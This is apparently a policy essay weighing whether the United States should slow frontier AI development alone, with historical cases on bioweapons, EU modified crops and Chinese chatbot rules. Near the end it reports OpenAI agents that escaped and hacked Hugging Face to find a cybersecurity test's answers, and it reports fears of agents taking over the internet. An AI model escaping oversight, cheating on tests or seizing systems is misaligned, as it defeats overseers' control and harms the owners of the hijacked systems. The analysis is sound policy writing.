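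This is good evidence that China isn't racing to build superintelligence, but weaker evidence that it would slow down if the United States did. A country that wants cheap, widely used AI has no obvious reason to stop improving its models because a competitor has paused. Victor Gao of the Centre for China and Globalisation, a Chinese think tank, said that China would never allow any country to achieve AI dominance. If the Chinese government agrees with him, American restraint might ease its fear of American dominance, but China would probably continue developing AI at least until it caught up.

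People who oppose government limits on AI may still accept a slowdown. Two writers at the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, took different positions in September. Howell (2026), in *Should Governments Regulate an AI Model Development Slowdown?*, wanted AI's leaders to find their own solutions instead of passing the problem to politicians. Hal Brands, in *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China* (2026), called for restraint on the condition that China reciprocate.

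David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, told worried companies to "go ahead" and slow down without asking anyone's permission. He suspected they were partly afraid of lawsuits over harm their products might cause. His answer is hard to reconcile with Bessent's, because China gains ground if the leading American companies slow down, whether or not the government told them to.

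### Work that moves to less careful places

People who can do dangerous research usually want to continue, so a national ban may only move them to a country that supervises them less, as Ramakrishnan warned about biology. For AI, Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI programmes in 37 countries, several run by people who dismissed safety concerns.

But the number of programmes is a poor measure of what they can do. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion in 2026, while Alibaba, one of China's largest AI companies, planned to invest about $53 billion over three years, according to Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*. If an American laboratory paused its work, researchers who left could not take its data centres with them.

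Moving research abroad is easier in biology than in AI, because a small team can do important work in an ordinary laboratory. Start-ups that want to edit embryos were already looking for permissive countries in 2025. In AI, the obstacle to moving will probably weaken with time, because Rendall and colleagues expect that better algorithms will eventually let people build superintelligence on widely accessible hardware. A short pause would therefore push little frontier AI work abroad, but a very long one might push a lot.

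### Cures and defences

Biotechnology can treat diseases and help a country detect and respond to a biological attack, so a country that neglects the science loses cures and, if hostile states have biological weapons programmes, is exposed to them. The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, which advises Congress, makes this case in *What Is Biotechnology, and How Will It Shape America’s Future?* It cites an estimate that existing biotechnologies could treat 45% of the world's disease burden, and notes that by 1987 the Soviet weapons programme was making more than 5,000 tons of anthrax a year.

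Yet the commission wants the United States to keep its own prohibition on biological weapons, even though it says other countries have offensive programmes. So it accepts unilateral restraint on the most dangerous use of biology but wants speed nearly everywhere else. Gene therapy for sickle cell disease, one of its examples, doesn't require making a virus more harmful. The argument for speed is stronger when the same experiment produces both the defence and the danger, as in research on how a pathogen might evade a vaccine.

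Supporters of racing make a similar argument for AI. If AGI does what people intend, it could cure diseases and speed up economic growth, so it is better to have it sooner. A delay would postpone these benefits, and people who die in the meantime would never receive them.

Suppose a one-year delay in research leads to a million deaths that new treatments would have prevented. If the delay also lowers by one percentage point the chance of a catastrophe that would kill 100 million people, it prevents a million deaths on average, and the two effects cancel out. When one country pauses alone, its patients may still wait the full extra year for treatments while the risk falls by much less than a percentage point, because rival countries are still working.

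### Who sets the rules

Brands (2025) argues in *How the US Could Lose the AI Arms Race to China* that the country that leads in an important technology also tends to set the rules for it. If so, a cautious country that falls behind can no longer make others careful and may have to live with rules it opposes. Colin Kahl, a former senior defence official, worried in a Carnegie Endowment interview that if China dominated AI, Chinese models would spread the Communist Party's values. The biotechnology commission thinks that the countries that master the combination of AI and biology will shape how it is used for decades, perhaps centuries.

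The commission's evidence on China is uneven. Its most serious charge is that Chinese authorities have already collected genomic data from millions of people in Xinjiang to identify Uyghurs. It also accuses China of withholding information and samples early in the COVID-19 pandemic, and describes a policy of merging civilian and military research to build a world-class army by 2049. It is less convincing when it treats He Jiankui's gene-edited babies as a sign of where China is heading, since China jailed him for that work.

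Even if the commission is right about China, its explanation of American decline gives little reason to loosen safety rules. When borrowing became more expensive, investors moved from experimental biotechnology to safer medical products. Federal research spending fell from nearly 2% of GDP in the 1960s to 0.6%. Companies also face slow and complex procedures for bringing products to market. Ending the July ban on dangerous gain-of-function research would not fix any of these problems.

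A country can also set rules without leading the technology, as the EU does for American companies that sell AI in Europe. When the United States led in recombinant DNA research, other countries copied its cautious guidelines. That supports the idea that leaders set rules, though a leader must first adopt rules that others can copy.

### Danger to the country that races

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum try to show that caution serves a state's own interest. Racing means giving up some safety for speed, an AI catastrophe wouldn't spare the winner, and being first may not bring lasting dominance. They start with payoffs that a supporter of racing might accept and then correct two of them. These are one state's payoffs, where higher numbers are better:

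| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| State holds back | 3 | 0 |
| State races | 4, corrected to 3 | 2, corrected to 1 |

With the original numbers, racing has the higher payoff whatever the rival does. In the revised version, the payoff of 2 falls to 1 because a race between two states makes a catastrophe more likely, and the payoff of 4 falls to 3 because a winner may not stay far enough ahead to dominate anyone. A rival could steal the model's weights, train its own model on the winner's outputs, or sabotage the winner's data centres. AI companies were generally thought to be at level two or three on a common five-level computer security scale, and only level five would stop a determined attack by a well-resourced state.

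In the corrected table, racing no longer always scores higher than holding back, but it never scores lower. Both choices score 3 if the rival holds back, while racing scores 1 and holding back scores 0 if the rival races. The case for holding back therefore depends on whether restraint makes the rival more likely to hold back too.

Suppose there is a 25% chance that the rival holds back if the state races. Racing is then worth 1.5 on average (0.25 × 3 + 0.75 × 1). Holding back is worth 3 times the chance that the rival also holds back, so it is the better choice only if restraint raises that chance from 25% to more than 50%. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn against relying on the exact numbers. But for any payoffs in the same order, holding back is better only if the state has some reason to expect the rival to respond.

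They leave aside the possibility that losing control of AI would be far worse than losing to a rival. If so, a race between both sides could be worth less than 0. The payoff for holding back while a rival races would also be lower, because that rival could cause the catastrophe alone.

### Testing without the power to stop

*Against racing to AGI* also argues that a racing state wastes much of its own safety research. Much AI safety research shows developers how dangerous a model is. That knowledge prevents harm only if someone can stop the work when the results are bad, and a state determined to win can't easily stop.

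The argument uses a simple model by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. In this model, development is safe as long as a developer's most capable system stays below the level of capability the developer knows how to handle. Safety research raises that level, and testing shows how close the system is to it. If the system is about to pass that level, someone has to hold development back.

Racing also leaves less time for research. If racing doubled the pace of development, developers might replace each generation of models after six months instead of twelve. Researchers would have half as long to study each generation, or to use it for safety work, before a more capable one arrived.

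Some AI companies reply that safety research needs the newest models, because results from weaker models may not apply to stronger ones and capable models can do some of the research. This is a good argument against stopping permanently at today's level, but a weaker one for developing models quickly, since slower development would still produce the stronger models and would give researchers more time to study each one.

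Competitors still have some ability to stop. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg pointed out that his company had delayed its Muse agent over safety concerns without demanding that rivals do the same, according to The Indian Express' *The AI safety debate*. OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training by reward, after its security incidents. But delaying one product or training run is much easier than holding back for a year while others advance. A state that takes this argument seriously should make sure it can stop, even if it doesn't stop now.

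### Rules that cost little speed

Politicians also cite the race with other states as a reason to oppose rules that would hardly slow anyone down. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, calls this the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country becomes safer by giving up safety oversight to win in AI. It assumes that a lead gained this way will last, that rules slow developers a great deal, and that the extra speed makes the country more secure overall.

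In 2025, supporters of a ten-year ban on state AI laws warned that the United States would lose to China without it. The House passed the ban, but it never became law. State AI laws cover much more than training frontier models, so competition with China was a poor reason to block all of them.

Abiri doubts that leads last. He cites Stanford's 2025 AI Index, which shows that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in 13 months. But Brookings more recently found that American models still had a clear overall lead. If leads are short, a country gains little of lasting value by abandoning its rules, but it could also lose its position quickly if it stopped development.

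He relies heavily on environmental rules to argue that regulation costs little, and one review found that those rules generally have small effects on competitiveness. The measured costs of other rules vary too widely to show whether regulating AI would cost little.

Some of the politicians he might criticise hold less extreme positions than their slogans suggest. Johnson said in March 2026 that America would win if the government "resists the siren song of control", according to Fox News, but in September he accepted the need for "some guardrails". Bessent told a House committee that the administration had spent six months on a framework for safety and faster innovation, according to Yeni Şafak's *US balances AI innovation and safety in tech race with China*.

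Abiri's argument is most useful for judging particular rules, because it requires opponents to show how much each one would slow development. A duty to report accidents would probably slow it very little, and a duty to protect model weights could even help a country keep its lead. But the argument can't justify a halt to frontier training, because the purpose of a halt is to slow development.

### War and loss of control

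Rendall and colleagues argue that if a country starts a race to superintelligence, it could lose the race, it could provoke a war, or people could lose control of AI altogether.

Critics of an AI race argue that it would make war more likely. It would speed up the automation of military decisions and leave leaders less time to think in a crisis. AI is also harder to count than missiles, so two governments could each believe that they would win a war. And a state that expected its rival to gain a decisive advantage might attack first.

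Some people doubt that the United States and China would go to war over superintelligence. Both have nuclear weapons, and the political scientist James Fearon expects countermeasures to protect nuclear forces even against superintelligence. Leaders who dismiss superintelligence as science fiction are also unlikely to go to war over it.

A unilateral pause could create some of the same danger, because it could also shift the balance of power, which is the source of the fear. If China pulled ahead while the United States held back, American officials who share Bessent's view might consider sabotage or an attack. The risk of war is therefore a good reason not to race ahead, but it isn't evidence that stopping alone is safer.

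The danger of losing control weakens Trump's claim that winning would help address the risks. A country that wins by skipping safety precautions may have an AI it can't control. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that even if the AI does what its owners want, someone still has to prevent its misuse and avoid a war with the losing side. Those tasks need laws and diplomacy, which take time.

### The unilateralist's curse

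Suppose five countries could each run the same dangerous experiment, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe. If they judge independently and any of them can go ahead alone, the chance that at least one does is 41% (1 − 0.9⁵). The least cautious country decides the outcome for everyone. This problem is called the unilateralist's curse, and Rendall and colleagues apply it to AI.

If one of the five stops for good, the total chance of a mistake falls only to 34%. A country that volunteers to stop is probably more careful than the others. If it had a 2% chance of a mistake and each of the others had a 10% chance, its withdrawal would lower the total from about 36% to 34%.

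If all five agree to go ahead only when at least three of them judge the experiment safe, the chance of a mistaken decision falls below 1%. Real governments read the same studies and may make the same mistakes, so an agreement would help less than that. Still, the example shows why the curse is a reason for states to act by agreement and weakens the case for one state stopping alone.

The unilateralist's curse is especially serious when a single laboratory or company can publish a dangerous genetic sequence or a model's weights, because nobody can reverse that decision.

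One state's restraint has more effect if other states depend on its work. On September 8, American agencies accused Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens (units of text) from American models. If American companies stopped releasing better models, anyone who relied on copying them would slow down too.

A single state can also make everyone safer by sharing protective methods. Rendall and colleagues give the example of permissive action links, locks that hinder unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The United States shared information about them with the Soviet Union because it did not want its rival to lose control of a bomb. A country that solved part of the problem of controlling AI would have the same reason to share its solution.

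Some of the strongest supporters of halting frontier AI development want countries to halt together. David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, called for an immediate, indefinite international moratorium. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t* gives two reasons to doubt that even a conditional pause could work: Washington would have to accept a freeze without being able to verify Beijing's compliance, and Beijing would have to pause while American companies were ahead.

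### Disagreements over facts and values

Better evidence could settle some of these disputes, but others would remain even if everyone agreed on the probabilities. Bessent told the House committee, "It does matter whether the good guys or the bad guys have this." Someone could accept his forecast of what China will do and still disagree about how much danger is worth risking to keep China from leading. Rendall and colleagues add that an American monopoly on superintelligence could also empower a dictator at home.

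People also differ on how much risk a government may impose on others. Nick Reese, a former Homeland Security official, said in *The problem with slowing down AI*, published in The Times of Israel, that society tolerates significant AI failures but not airline crashes. Airline passengers choose to fly, whereas people in Brazil or Kenya would share the danger from an American or Chinese project without a say in it.

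| Disagreement | Kind | Reasons to hold back alone | Reasons not to |
|---|---|---|---|
| How large is the risk? | Fact | Racing makes a catastrophe more likely, and it would also hit the winner | Trump expects many of the feared events not to happen |
| What is winning worth? | Fact | A lead may last only months, and rivals can copy or steal the technology | Bessent thinks American defences would count for nothing if China pulled away |
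| How will the rival respond? | Fact | China isn't obviously racing to superintelligence, and an American race could provoke it | China may carry on anyway, and some work may move to less careful places |
| Whose rule is acceptable? | Value | Unchecked American power would also be dangerous | Chinese dominance would be much worse than American leadership |
| How much risk may a state impose on others? | Value | People abroad would share the danger without a say | A government owes its own citizens security, and delay harms patients waiting for cures |

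## When one state was stricter than its rivals

Past cases show how rivals have responded to restraint, although nobody can know in advance how a rival will respond. The United States gave up biological weapons in 1969. The European Union stopped approving genetically modified crops in 1998, and China began regulating chatbots in 2023, when the United States had no comparable law. The same questions apply to each case: why the government held back, what its rivals knew, what they did, and what the stricter side lost.

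### Nixon's renunciation

On November 25, 1969, President Richard Nixon renounced all biological weapons for the United States, including those meant to sicken people rather than kill them. In February 1970 he added toxins, the poisons that living things produce. The army then destroyed its stocks, which included more than 200 pounds of anthrax. Nixon made these decisions unilaterally, regardless of what the Soviet Union did.

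Issues in Science and Technology's *Biological warfare*, a review of a book on the American programme, notes that Nixon ended the programme when 25 years of work on the weapons had finally succeeded. But officials doubted that the weapons were worth having. In October 1969 the staff of the National Security Council gave the officials reviewing the policy a summary of the arguments. Biological agents were cheap and highly toxic, but they were also unpredictable and might spread beyond the target. A germ attack would take time to notice, and a counterattack would take more time to infect anyone, so the threat of retaliating with germs was a weak deterrent. In an all-out nuclear war, germs would probably add nothing. The staff saw a possible military advantage only in using incapacitating agents first, against a poorly prepared enemy that couldn't hit back.

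Every agency except the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who head the armed services, agreed to keep only defensive research.

The staff also noted that almost any industrial country could make these weapons, so their spread was a concern. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist and former colleague of Nixon's adviser Henry Kissinger, argued that a country with nuclear weapons had little use for a cheap alternative and a lot to lose if poorer countries copied it. *The Nixon Administration's Decision to End U.S. Biological Warfare Programs* (Wampler, 2001), a collection of declassified papers, reports that Meselson sent Kissinger studies of the weapons' high risk and limited use.

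Politics also favoured the decision. The defence secretary, Melvin Laird, had asked for the review because the Vietnam War was feeding criticism that he expected to grow. The day after the announcement, Nixon had Kissinger tell the White House staff that Lyndon Johnson, the previous president, could not have done it.

The renunciation was incomplete. Nixon allowed research on offensive techniques when it was needed to develop defences, and Kissinger ordered an annual review of the remaining research in *National Security Decision Memorandum 35*. The CIA broke the ban by keeping a small stockpile that included 100 grams of anthrax. Senate hearings exposed the stockpile in 1975.

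### The treaty and the secret expansion

Britain had proposed a treaty against biological weapons, and the Soviet Union dropped its opposition in 1971. American and Soviet negotiators then removed the British draft's ban on research and its system of on-site inspections. People drafting agreements on AI still study these omissions. Countries began signing the resulting Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972, and it took effect in March 1975.

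Leitenberg (2014) reports in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* that the Communist Party's Central Committee approved a massive expansion of the Soviet germ weapons programme at the end of 1971, a few months before the signing. FAS's *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* describes the result as by far the largest and most sophisticated programme of its kind. It had 40 to 50 sites and employed about 65,000 people, according to Smithson's *Factors in illicit bioweapons programs*. Smithson relies partly on a former deputy director of Biopreparat, the supposedly civilian organisation that ran much of the programme. Scientists used genetic engineering to make bacteria resist antibiotics and vaccines. At least seven factories were ready to start making thousands of tons of agent within a year of an order.

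In April 1979 anthrax broke out in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. After Western newspapers reported the outbreak, American analysts re-examined satellite images from that spring and found roadblocks and decontamination trucks around a military site in the city, according to the National Security Archive, a research group in Washington. This was suggestive but not proof, and Meselson thought for years that the meat story was plausible. *The Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak of 1979* (1994), which he and his colleagues wrote after visiting the city, settled the question. It showed that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the military site, and that farm animals had died further along the same line.

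By then the programme was no longer secret. The director of a Soviet laboratory had defected to Britain in 1989. American and British leaders and officials raised the matter with the Soviet government as many as 15 times between May 1990 and July 1991. Mikhail Gorbachev kept denying that the programme existed, although party documents show that he knew about it. In 1992 the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted that it existed and promised to let foreign inspectors into the military laboratories. The talks on access had broken down by 1996. Under Vladimir Putin, Russian officials went back to claiming that the work had all been defensive.

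Biological weapons were much harder to observe than *The Tragedy of Productivity* suggests. The Soviet Union had dozens of facilities, and outsiders learned what they were for mainly because an insider left.

### Why Moscow went on

There is little evidence on motives. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) explains that the official papers on the decision are still classified. The scientists who later talked had worked in the civilian part of the programme and lacked the clearance to know how the leadership decided.

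The Soviet programme began in 1928, so it wasn't a response to Nixon. By the late 1960s it was doing badly. One of its scientists later recalled that the military command had considered closing it, partly because nuclear weapons seemed to make it unnecessary. In the full National Defense University study, *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, Zilinskas suggests that Nixon's decision may have strengthened the programme's doubters. American restraint could therefore have encouraged Soviet restraint if nobody in Moscow had wanted to expand the programme.

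Yuri Ovchinnikov, an ambitious biochemist who advised the Soviet leadership, wanted the opposite. Soviet genetics was far behind because Stalin and Khrushchev had backed Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist who denied that genes exist, and had suppressed Lysenko's critics. Ovchinnikov needed a lot of money to catch up. He supposedly said that the Central Committee would refuse to pay for ten new drugs, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support". Whether or not he said it, most of the former weapons scientists whom Leitenberg and Zilinskas interviewed considered him the most influential person behind the expansion. He had an ally in General Yefim Smirnov, who ran the existing programme and had to defend it against colleagues who thought it useless.

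They argued that the Americans would use genetic engineering to make weapons. The General Staff was inclined to listen, because it thought the Soviet Union was behind in the nuclear arms race and because Soviet and Chinese troops had fought on the border in 1969. The idea was more attractive because a secret program was unlikely to be discovered under a treaty without inspections.

It is harder to say whether anyone in Moscow believed the Americans had really stopped. Journalists watched the Americans destroy their stocks. In August 1972 the Soviet health minister toured former weapons buildings that were becoming cancer laboratories, and complained that the visit was superficial. At compulsory briefings, KGB officers told Soviet weapons scientists that the American programme was continuing. Zilinskas thinks the heads of the intelligence services must have known it had stopped but may not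 have passed this on.

The United States had also given the Soviets a reason for suspicion. Since 1965 the FBI and the US Army had been feeding them false information about chemical and biological weapons. Even after Nixon's announcement, the FBI and the Army used a double agent to tell Moscow that the United States still had a secret germ weapons programme. The White House found out early in 1971, and the messages stopped by the middle of that year. Leitenberg interviewed former Soviet officials and scientists and concluded that the deception made no difference. He adds that it never appears in Central Committee papers from 1986 to 1992, but that is weak evidence, because those papers date from at least 14 years after the committee approved the expansion. Wampler considers the CIA's hidden stockpile a likely Soviet motive. The stockpile became public more than three years after the approval,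 too late to explain the original decision, though it could have helped Soviet officials justify carrying on.

The race models treat each state as a single decision-maker, which poorly describes Moscow in 1971. Germ weapons greatly benefited Ovchinnikov and Smirnov, even though they may have been of little use to the Soviet Union.

### Exploited, or cheap at the price?

Some people conclude that the Soviet Union exploited American restraint. It signed the treaty, violated it until the Soviet collapse and never faced a formal penalty. Its secrecy also left potential victims unprepared. Zilinskas judges that every NATO country would have been poorly protected against the weapons.

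But this shows only that the treaty failed to restrain Moscow, not that the United States lost by giving up its own weapons. The Soviets also had germ weapons when the Americans had them. Soviet leaders expanded their programme after the Second World War partly because they had learned of the joint American, British and Canadian one, and because an American weapons scientist, Theodor Rosebury, had published an article and a book that convinced them such weapons would work. Ovchinnikov's case would have been even easier to make if Nixon had kept his arsenal.

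The Soviet weapons also posed little direct threat to the United States, which had given up its own. They were designed for medium bombers, which could not reach any part of the continental United States except Alaska, and Leitenberg found no evidence of a germ warhead on a long-range missile. The likely targets were Europe and China. America's allies were therefore more exposed than America, and they needed vaccines, detectors and better intelligence more than they needed an American stock of anthrax. The United States still had nuclear weapons to deter an attack.

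The benefit was a rule that nearly every country now accepts, at least in public. The National Security Council's staff had pointed out that a purely defensive policy was the only option that would let the United States support the British draft treaty, so the convention would probably not have existed without the renunciation. About 190 states have joined the convention. Iraq and the Soviet Union built germ weapons in secret, so the rule doesn't stop a determined government. But it does make the weapons less useful because, as the National Defense University study notes, a government that has to hide a weapon can't use it to deter anyone.

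On balance, the United States lost very little by renouncing the weapons, mostly because they had been worth so little to it. The case is therefore a poor guide to what a government would lose by giving up something it considers decisive.

### Europe's stop on modified crops

After October 1998, the EU approved no new genetically modified crops for several years, although no law required it to stop. National governments took part in each approval decision, and in June 1999 Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg announced that they would block new approvals until the EU had rules for labelling and tracing modified food. Scientists had not found that the approved crops harmed anyone, but many Europeans no longer trusted officials on food. The British government had told the public for years that beef was safe, then admitted in 1996 that cattle with "mad cow disease" had probably infected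 people.

This policy was public, and rivals knew what Europe intended. Farmers in the United States, Canada and Argentina kept planting modified crops. American maize growers lost most of their European sales, worth about $300 million a year by the US government's estimate, because a shipload of maize might contain varieties that Europe hadn't approved. In May 2003 the three countries complained to the World Trade Organization.

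The EU approved a modified sweetcorn for food in May 2004, after its labelling rules had taken effect, ending a halt in approvals of more than five and a half years. In 2006 the trade judges ruled against the EU because it had caused "undue delay" in handling applications and because several member countries had banned approved crops without a proper risk assessment. They did not rule on whether modified crops were safe, and they left the EU free to require approval before sale.

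Research declined quickly. By 2003, according to the European Commission's own research centre, applications for field trials had fallen by 76% since 1998, and 61% of the private companies in its survey had cancelled a project on modified organisms in the previous four years. Besides the approval stop, European supermarkets' promises to remove modified ingredients from their own brands also contributed, because a company that won approval might still have had no customers.

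Seed companies moved their research more slowly. The German company BASF waited more than 13 years for permission to grow a potato with starch suited to papermaking. It got permission in 2010, gave up on the European market in January 2012, and moved the headquarters of its plant biotechnology business to North Carolina. But European companies own much of the industry. In 2018 another German company, Bayer, bought Monsanto, the American company that had dominated modified seeds, for about $63 billion, and BASF bought part of Bayer's existing seed business. A large part of the research and nearly all the planting take place outside Europe, so whether Europe became less competitive depends on whether one counts ownership, research or planting.

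Because of EU restrictions, only one genetically modified crop is still grown commercially there, an insect-resistant maize planted mostly in Spain. Yet European farmers import tens of millions of tonnes of soya products a year to feed their animals, most of them from modified plants, so modified crops still enter the European food supply.

It is hard to find a safety benefit that would justify the competitive disadvantage. In 2010 the Commission reviewed 130 research projects that the EU had funded over 25 years and concluded that genetic modification was not in itself riskier than conventional plant breeding. Some objections were about the power of a few seed companies or the heavy use of weedkillers on resistant crops rather than health, and the research didn't settle those. Still, governments had said they were waiting for labelling rules, but most stayed opposed after the rules arrived.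 In 2015 the EU formally allowed each country to forbid cultivation, and more than half did for all or part of their territory.

### The new rules for gene-edited plants

The old rules also applied to newer methods. In 2018 the EU's highest court decided that gene-edited plants counted as genetically modified organisms, even when the change could have happened naturally. As Food Online's *The European Parliament Approves The New Legislation On New Genomic Techniques (NGTs)* notes, those rules were more than two decades old when the EU replaced them. The Commission proposed a change in 2023, governments and Parliament reached a provisional deal in December 2025, and Parliament adopted it on June 17, 2026.

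The new EU law on genomic plants sorts them by their final genetic make-up instead of the method used to produce them. Plants in the first category have a limited number of changes that conventional breeding could also have produced. Once officials verify this, the plants count as ordinary ones, although seed bags must carry a label and a public database will list the varieties. Plants in the second category have more extensive changes. They still need a risk assessment and authorisation, and countries can ban farmers from growing them. According to The Brussels Times' *New EU genomic plant law provides for stricter labels*, plants that tolerate weedkillers or make their own insecticide can't qualify for the first category, and organic farmers can't use plants from either category.

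The European Parliament expects the law to bring plants that resist pests, cope with a changing climate, yield more and need fewer pesticides. Jessica Polfjärd, who steered the law through Parliament, called it a choice for "innovation, competitiveness, and food security", as WAM's *EP adopts new genomic techniques for plants* (2026) reported. Low-gluten wheat, disease-resistant potatoes and drought-tolerant maize are already on sale or nearly ready outside the EU. The law won't apply until two years after it enters into force, so European growers won't benefit before mid-2028, nearly 30 years after the halt on approvals began.

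Europe is the clearest example of a region that lost some of its standing in research through caution. It stayed cautious even after its stated reason for doing so no longer applied.

### China regulates chatbots first

China's internet regulator published draft rules for generative AI in April 2023, less than five months after ChatGPT appeared. The draft would have required companies to guarantee that their training data was truthful, and to retrain within three months any model that had produced forbidden content. The final rules, which took effect that August, were milder. They required companies only to take effective steps to improve the quality of their data, dropped the retraining deadline, and exempted research and products that the Chinese public couldn't use.

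In China, a company that offers the public a chatbot able to influence opinion must pass a security assessment and register the chatbot with the regulator. The chatbot has to uphold "core socialist values" and must not produce content that threatens the state. To test for this under a 2024 technical standard, companies need a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering 31 risks, and at least 90% of the model's answers to a sample of them must be acceptable. The model must also decline at least 95% of the questions it ought to refuse and no more than 5% of those it ought to answer, so a company can't pass by making a chatbot that avoids politics completely.

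American federal rules were much looser. In October 2023 President Biden ordered the developers of the largest models to report their safety test results to the government, but the models did not need approval, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The federal government had no approval process like China's until it improvised one in 2026.

### Whether the rules slowed Chinese companies

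China's rules delayed some launches. The search company Baidu presented its chatbot, Ernie Bot, in March 2023 but couldn't open it to everyone until August 31. An employee of an AI company in Hangzhou told the Financial Times in 2024 that the company's model had failed the first assessment for reasons that weren't clear, and that the process had taken months. Approvals then sped up, either because the regulator worked faster or because companies got better at passing. The regulator had registered 302 services by the end of 2024, 238 of them that year.

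Over the same period, Chinese models went from well behind the best American ones to within months of them. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that roughly matched one of OpenAI's best on several tests of mathematics and programming. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, had said the year before that his company's problem was the American restrictions on advanced chips, never money, and he did not mention Chinese regulation.

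This is decent evidence that a country can test chatbots before release and still catch up quickly. But China's rules did not restrict the work that matters most for catching up. A company could train as large a model as its chips allowed and experiment with it freely before facing the regulator. China's experience is therefore not evidence of what would happen to a country that restricted training.

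The rules also helped Chinese companies by protecting their home market. Foreign chatbots that don't follow the rules can't operate legally in China. OpenAI doesn't offer ChatGPT there, so Baidu and its domestic rivals never had to compete with it for Chinese users.

Most of the 31 risks concern political content, discrimination, business secrets and personal rights. Some of this is ordinary consumer protection, and much of it is censorship. Preventing a catastrophe was never the main purpose, and a model could pass by answering political questions correctly and still be able to help someone design a virus. American officials could read the rules as soon as China published them, but there is no sign that they saw any restraint to reciprocate. They tightened the export controls on chips in October 2023 for military reasons unrelated to chatbots.

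Later plans come closer to addressing the dangers that worry AI researchers. The Chinese government put a general AI law on its legislative agenda for 2023 and 2024, then left it out in 2025 in favour of narrower measures. In November 2026 the planning agency revived plans for legislation. If the promised safety standards bind companies during development, China will be restricting how they build models for the first time. The concessions to industry in the same plan suggest that the government doesn't intend to slow companies down much. It has not yet published a draft, so it is unclear which dangers developers would have to test for.

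### The three cases side by side

| | US biological weapons | EU modified crops | Chinese chatbots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why the government held back | Low military value, fear of spread, public criticism | Public distrust; no labelling rules | Control of political content, some consumer protection |
| What rivals knew | The announcement, which Soviet officials doubted or claimed to doubt | Everything | The published rules |
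| What rivals did | The Soviet Union signed a treaty and secretly expanded its programme | Kept planting, and won a trade case | Kept developing AI; the US restricted chips for other reasons |
| What the stricter side lost | Weapons it hardly valued | Field research, most cultivation, some export-quality science jobs | Months of delay before some launches |

A government is most likely to hold back where it expects to lose little. Nixon gave up germ weapons because his advisers thought them nearly useless, and the Chinese regulator softened its draft before it could do much harm to industry. Only Europe lost much through caution, but because governments choose when to be cautious, past cases make restraint look less harmful than it would be for something a government badly wanted.

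The three cases also differ in too many ways for anyone to tell which difference decided the outcome. One involved a secret weapon, one a farm product that rivals wanted to sell, and one a consumer service in a protected market. Nobody knows what would have happened in each case if the stricter government had acted like its rivals.

The verdict on a stricter policy can also depend on when it is judged. In 1975 the American renunciation of biological weapons looked like a complete success, because a new treaty was in force and the Soviet Union had signed it. In 1992 it looked naive to many people. Europe's losses on genetically modified crops took more than a decade to show in where companies had their headquarters. China's chatbot rules are only three years old, so their effects may not be visible yet.

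## Slowing down while keeping a lead

A country that is ahead can slow down for a while and still be first. In September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed that American AI companies slow down and spend the time on safety, while the US government kept advanced chips and the secrets of American models from China. He also wants an agreement with China, but the plan is meant to work for a time without one. How long it can work depends on the size of the American lead and how fast China closes it.

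### From the July letter to the September essay

On July 28, 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published the statement *Pacing the Frontier*. They wrote that the leading companies might be close to automating AI research, and that AI could then improve faster than people can understand or control it. They added that each company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" that a slowdown would need, but didn't ask anyone to slow down yet.

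The incident behind much of the alarm had just become public. OpenAI's escaped agents had hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) lists Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta among the signatories.

The signatories agreed on less than their number suggests. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, one OpenAI researcher who signed didn't know what form the tools should take. A signatory at Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive,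 Sam Altman, said his company had helped shape the wording and that he had discussed the need for pacing with the White House.

In January, Amodei still considered a slowdown basically impossible because autocracies would carry on if democracies stopped (Puel, 2026, *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)*). On September 12, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for changing his mind. AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer, a process called recursive self-improvement. He also feared that within 6 to 12 months, a group of AI agents as badly behaved as OpenAI's but more capable could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers.

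He proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this immediately, whatever its competitors did.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with help from governments where the law makes this difficult.
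3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify that the other side complies.

Companies would keep training models during the slowdown. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour. Researchers can learn a lot from current models, so he believes that "an extra year or two" before AI reaches critical levels could greatly reduce the danger.

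Until China joins in, the slowdown can't be larger than the lead, so Amodei wants to keep the lead as large as possible. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* lists the means he supports: restrictions on selling China advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, better protection against model theft, and measures against unauthorised distillation (training a model on a stronger model's outputs).

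### Support from competitors, refusal from Washington

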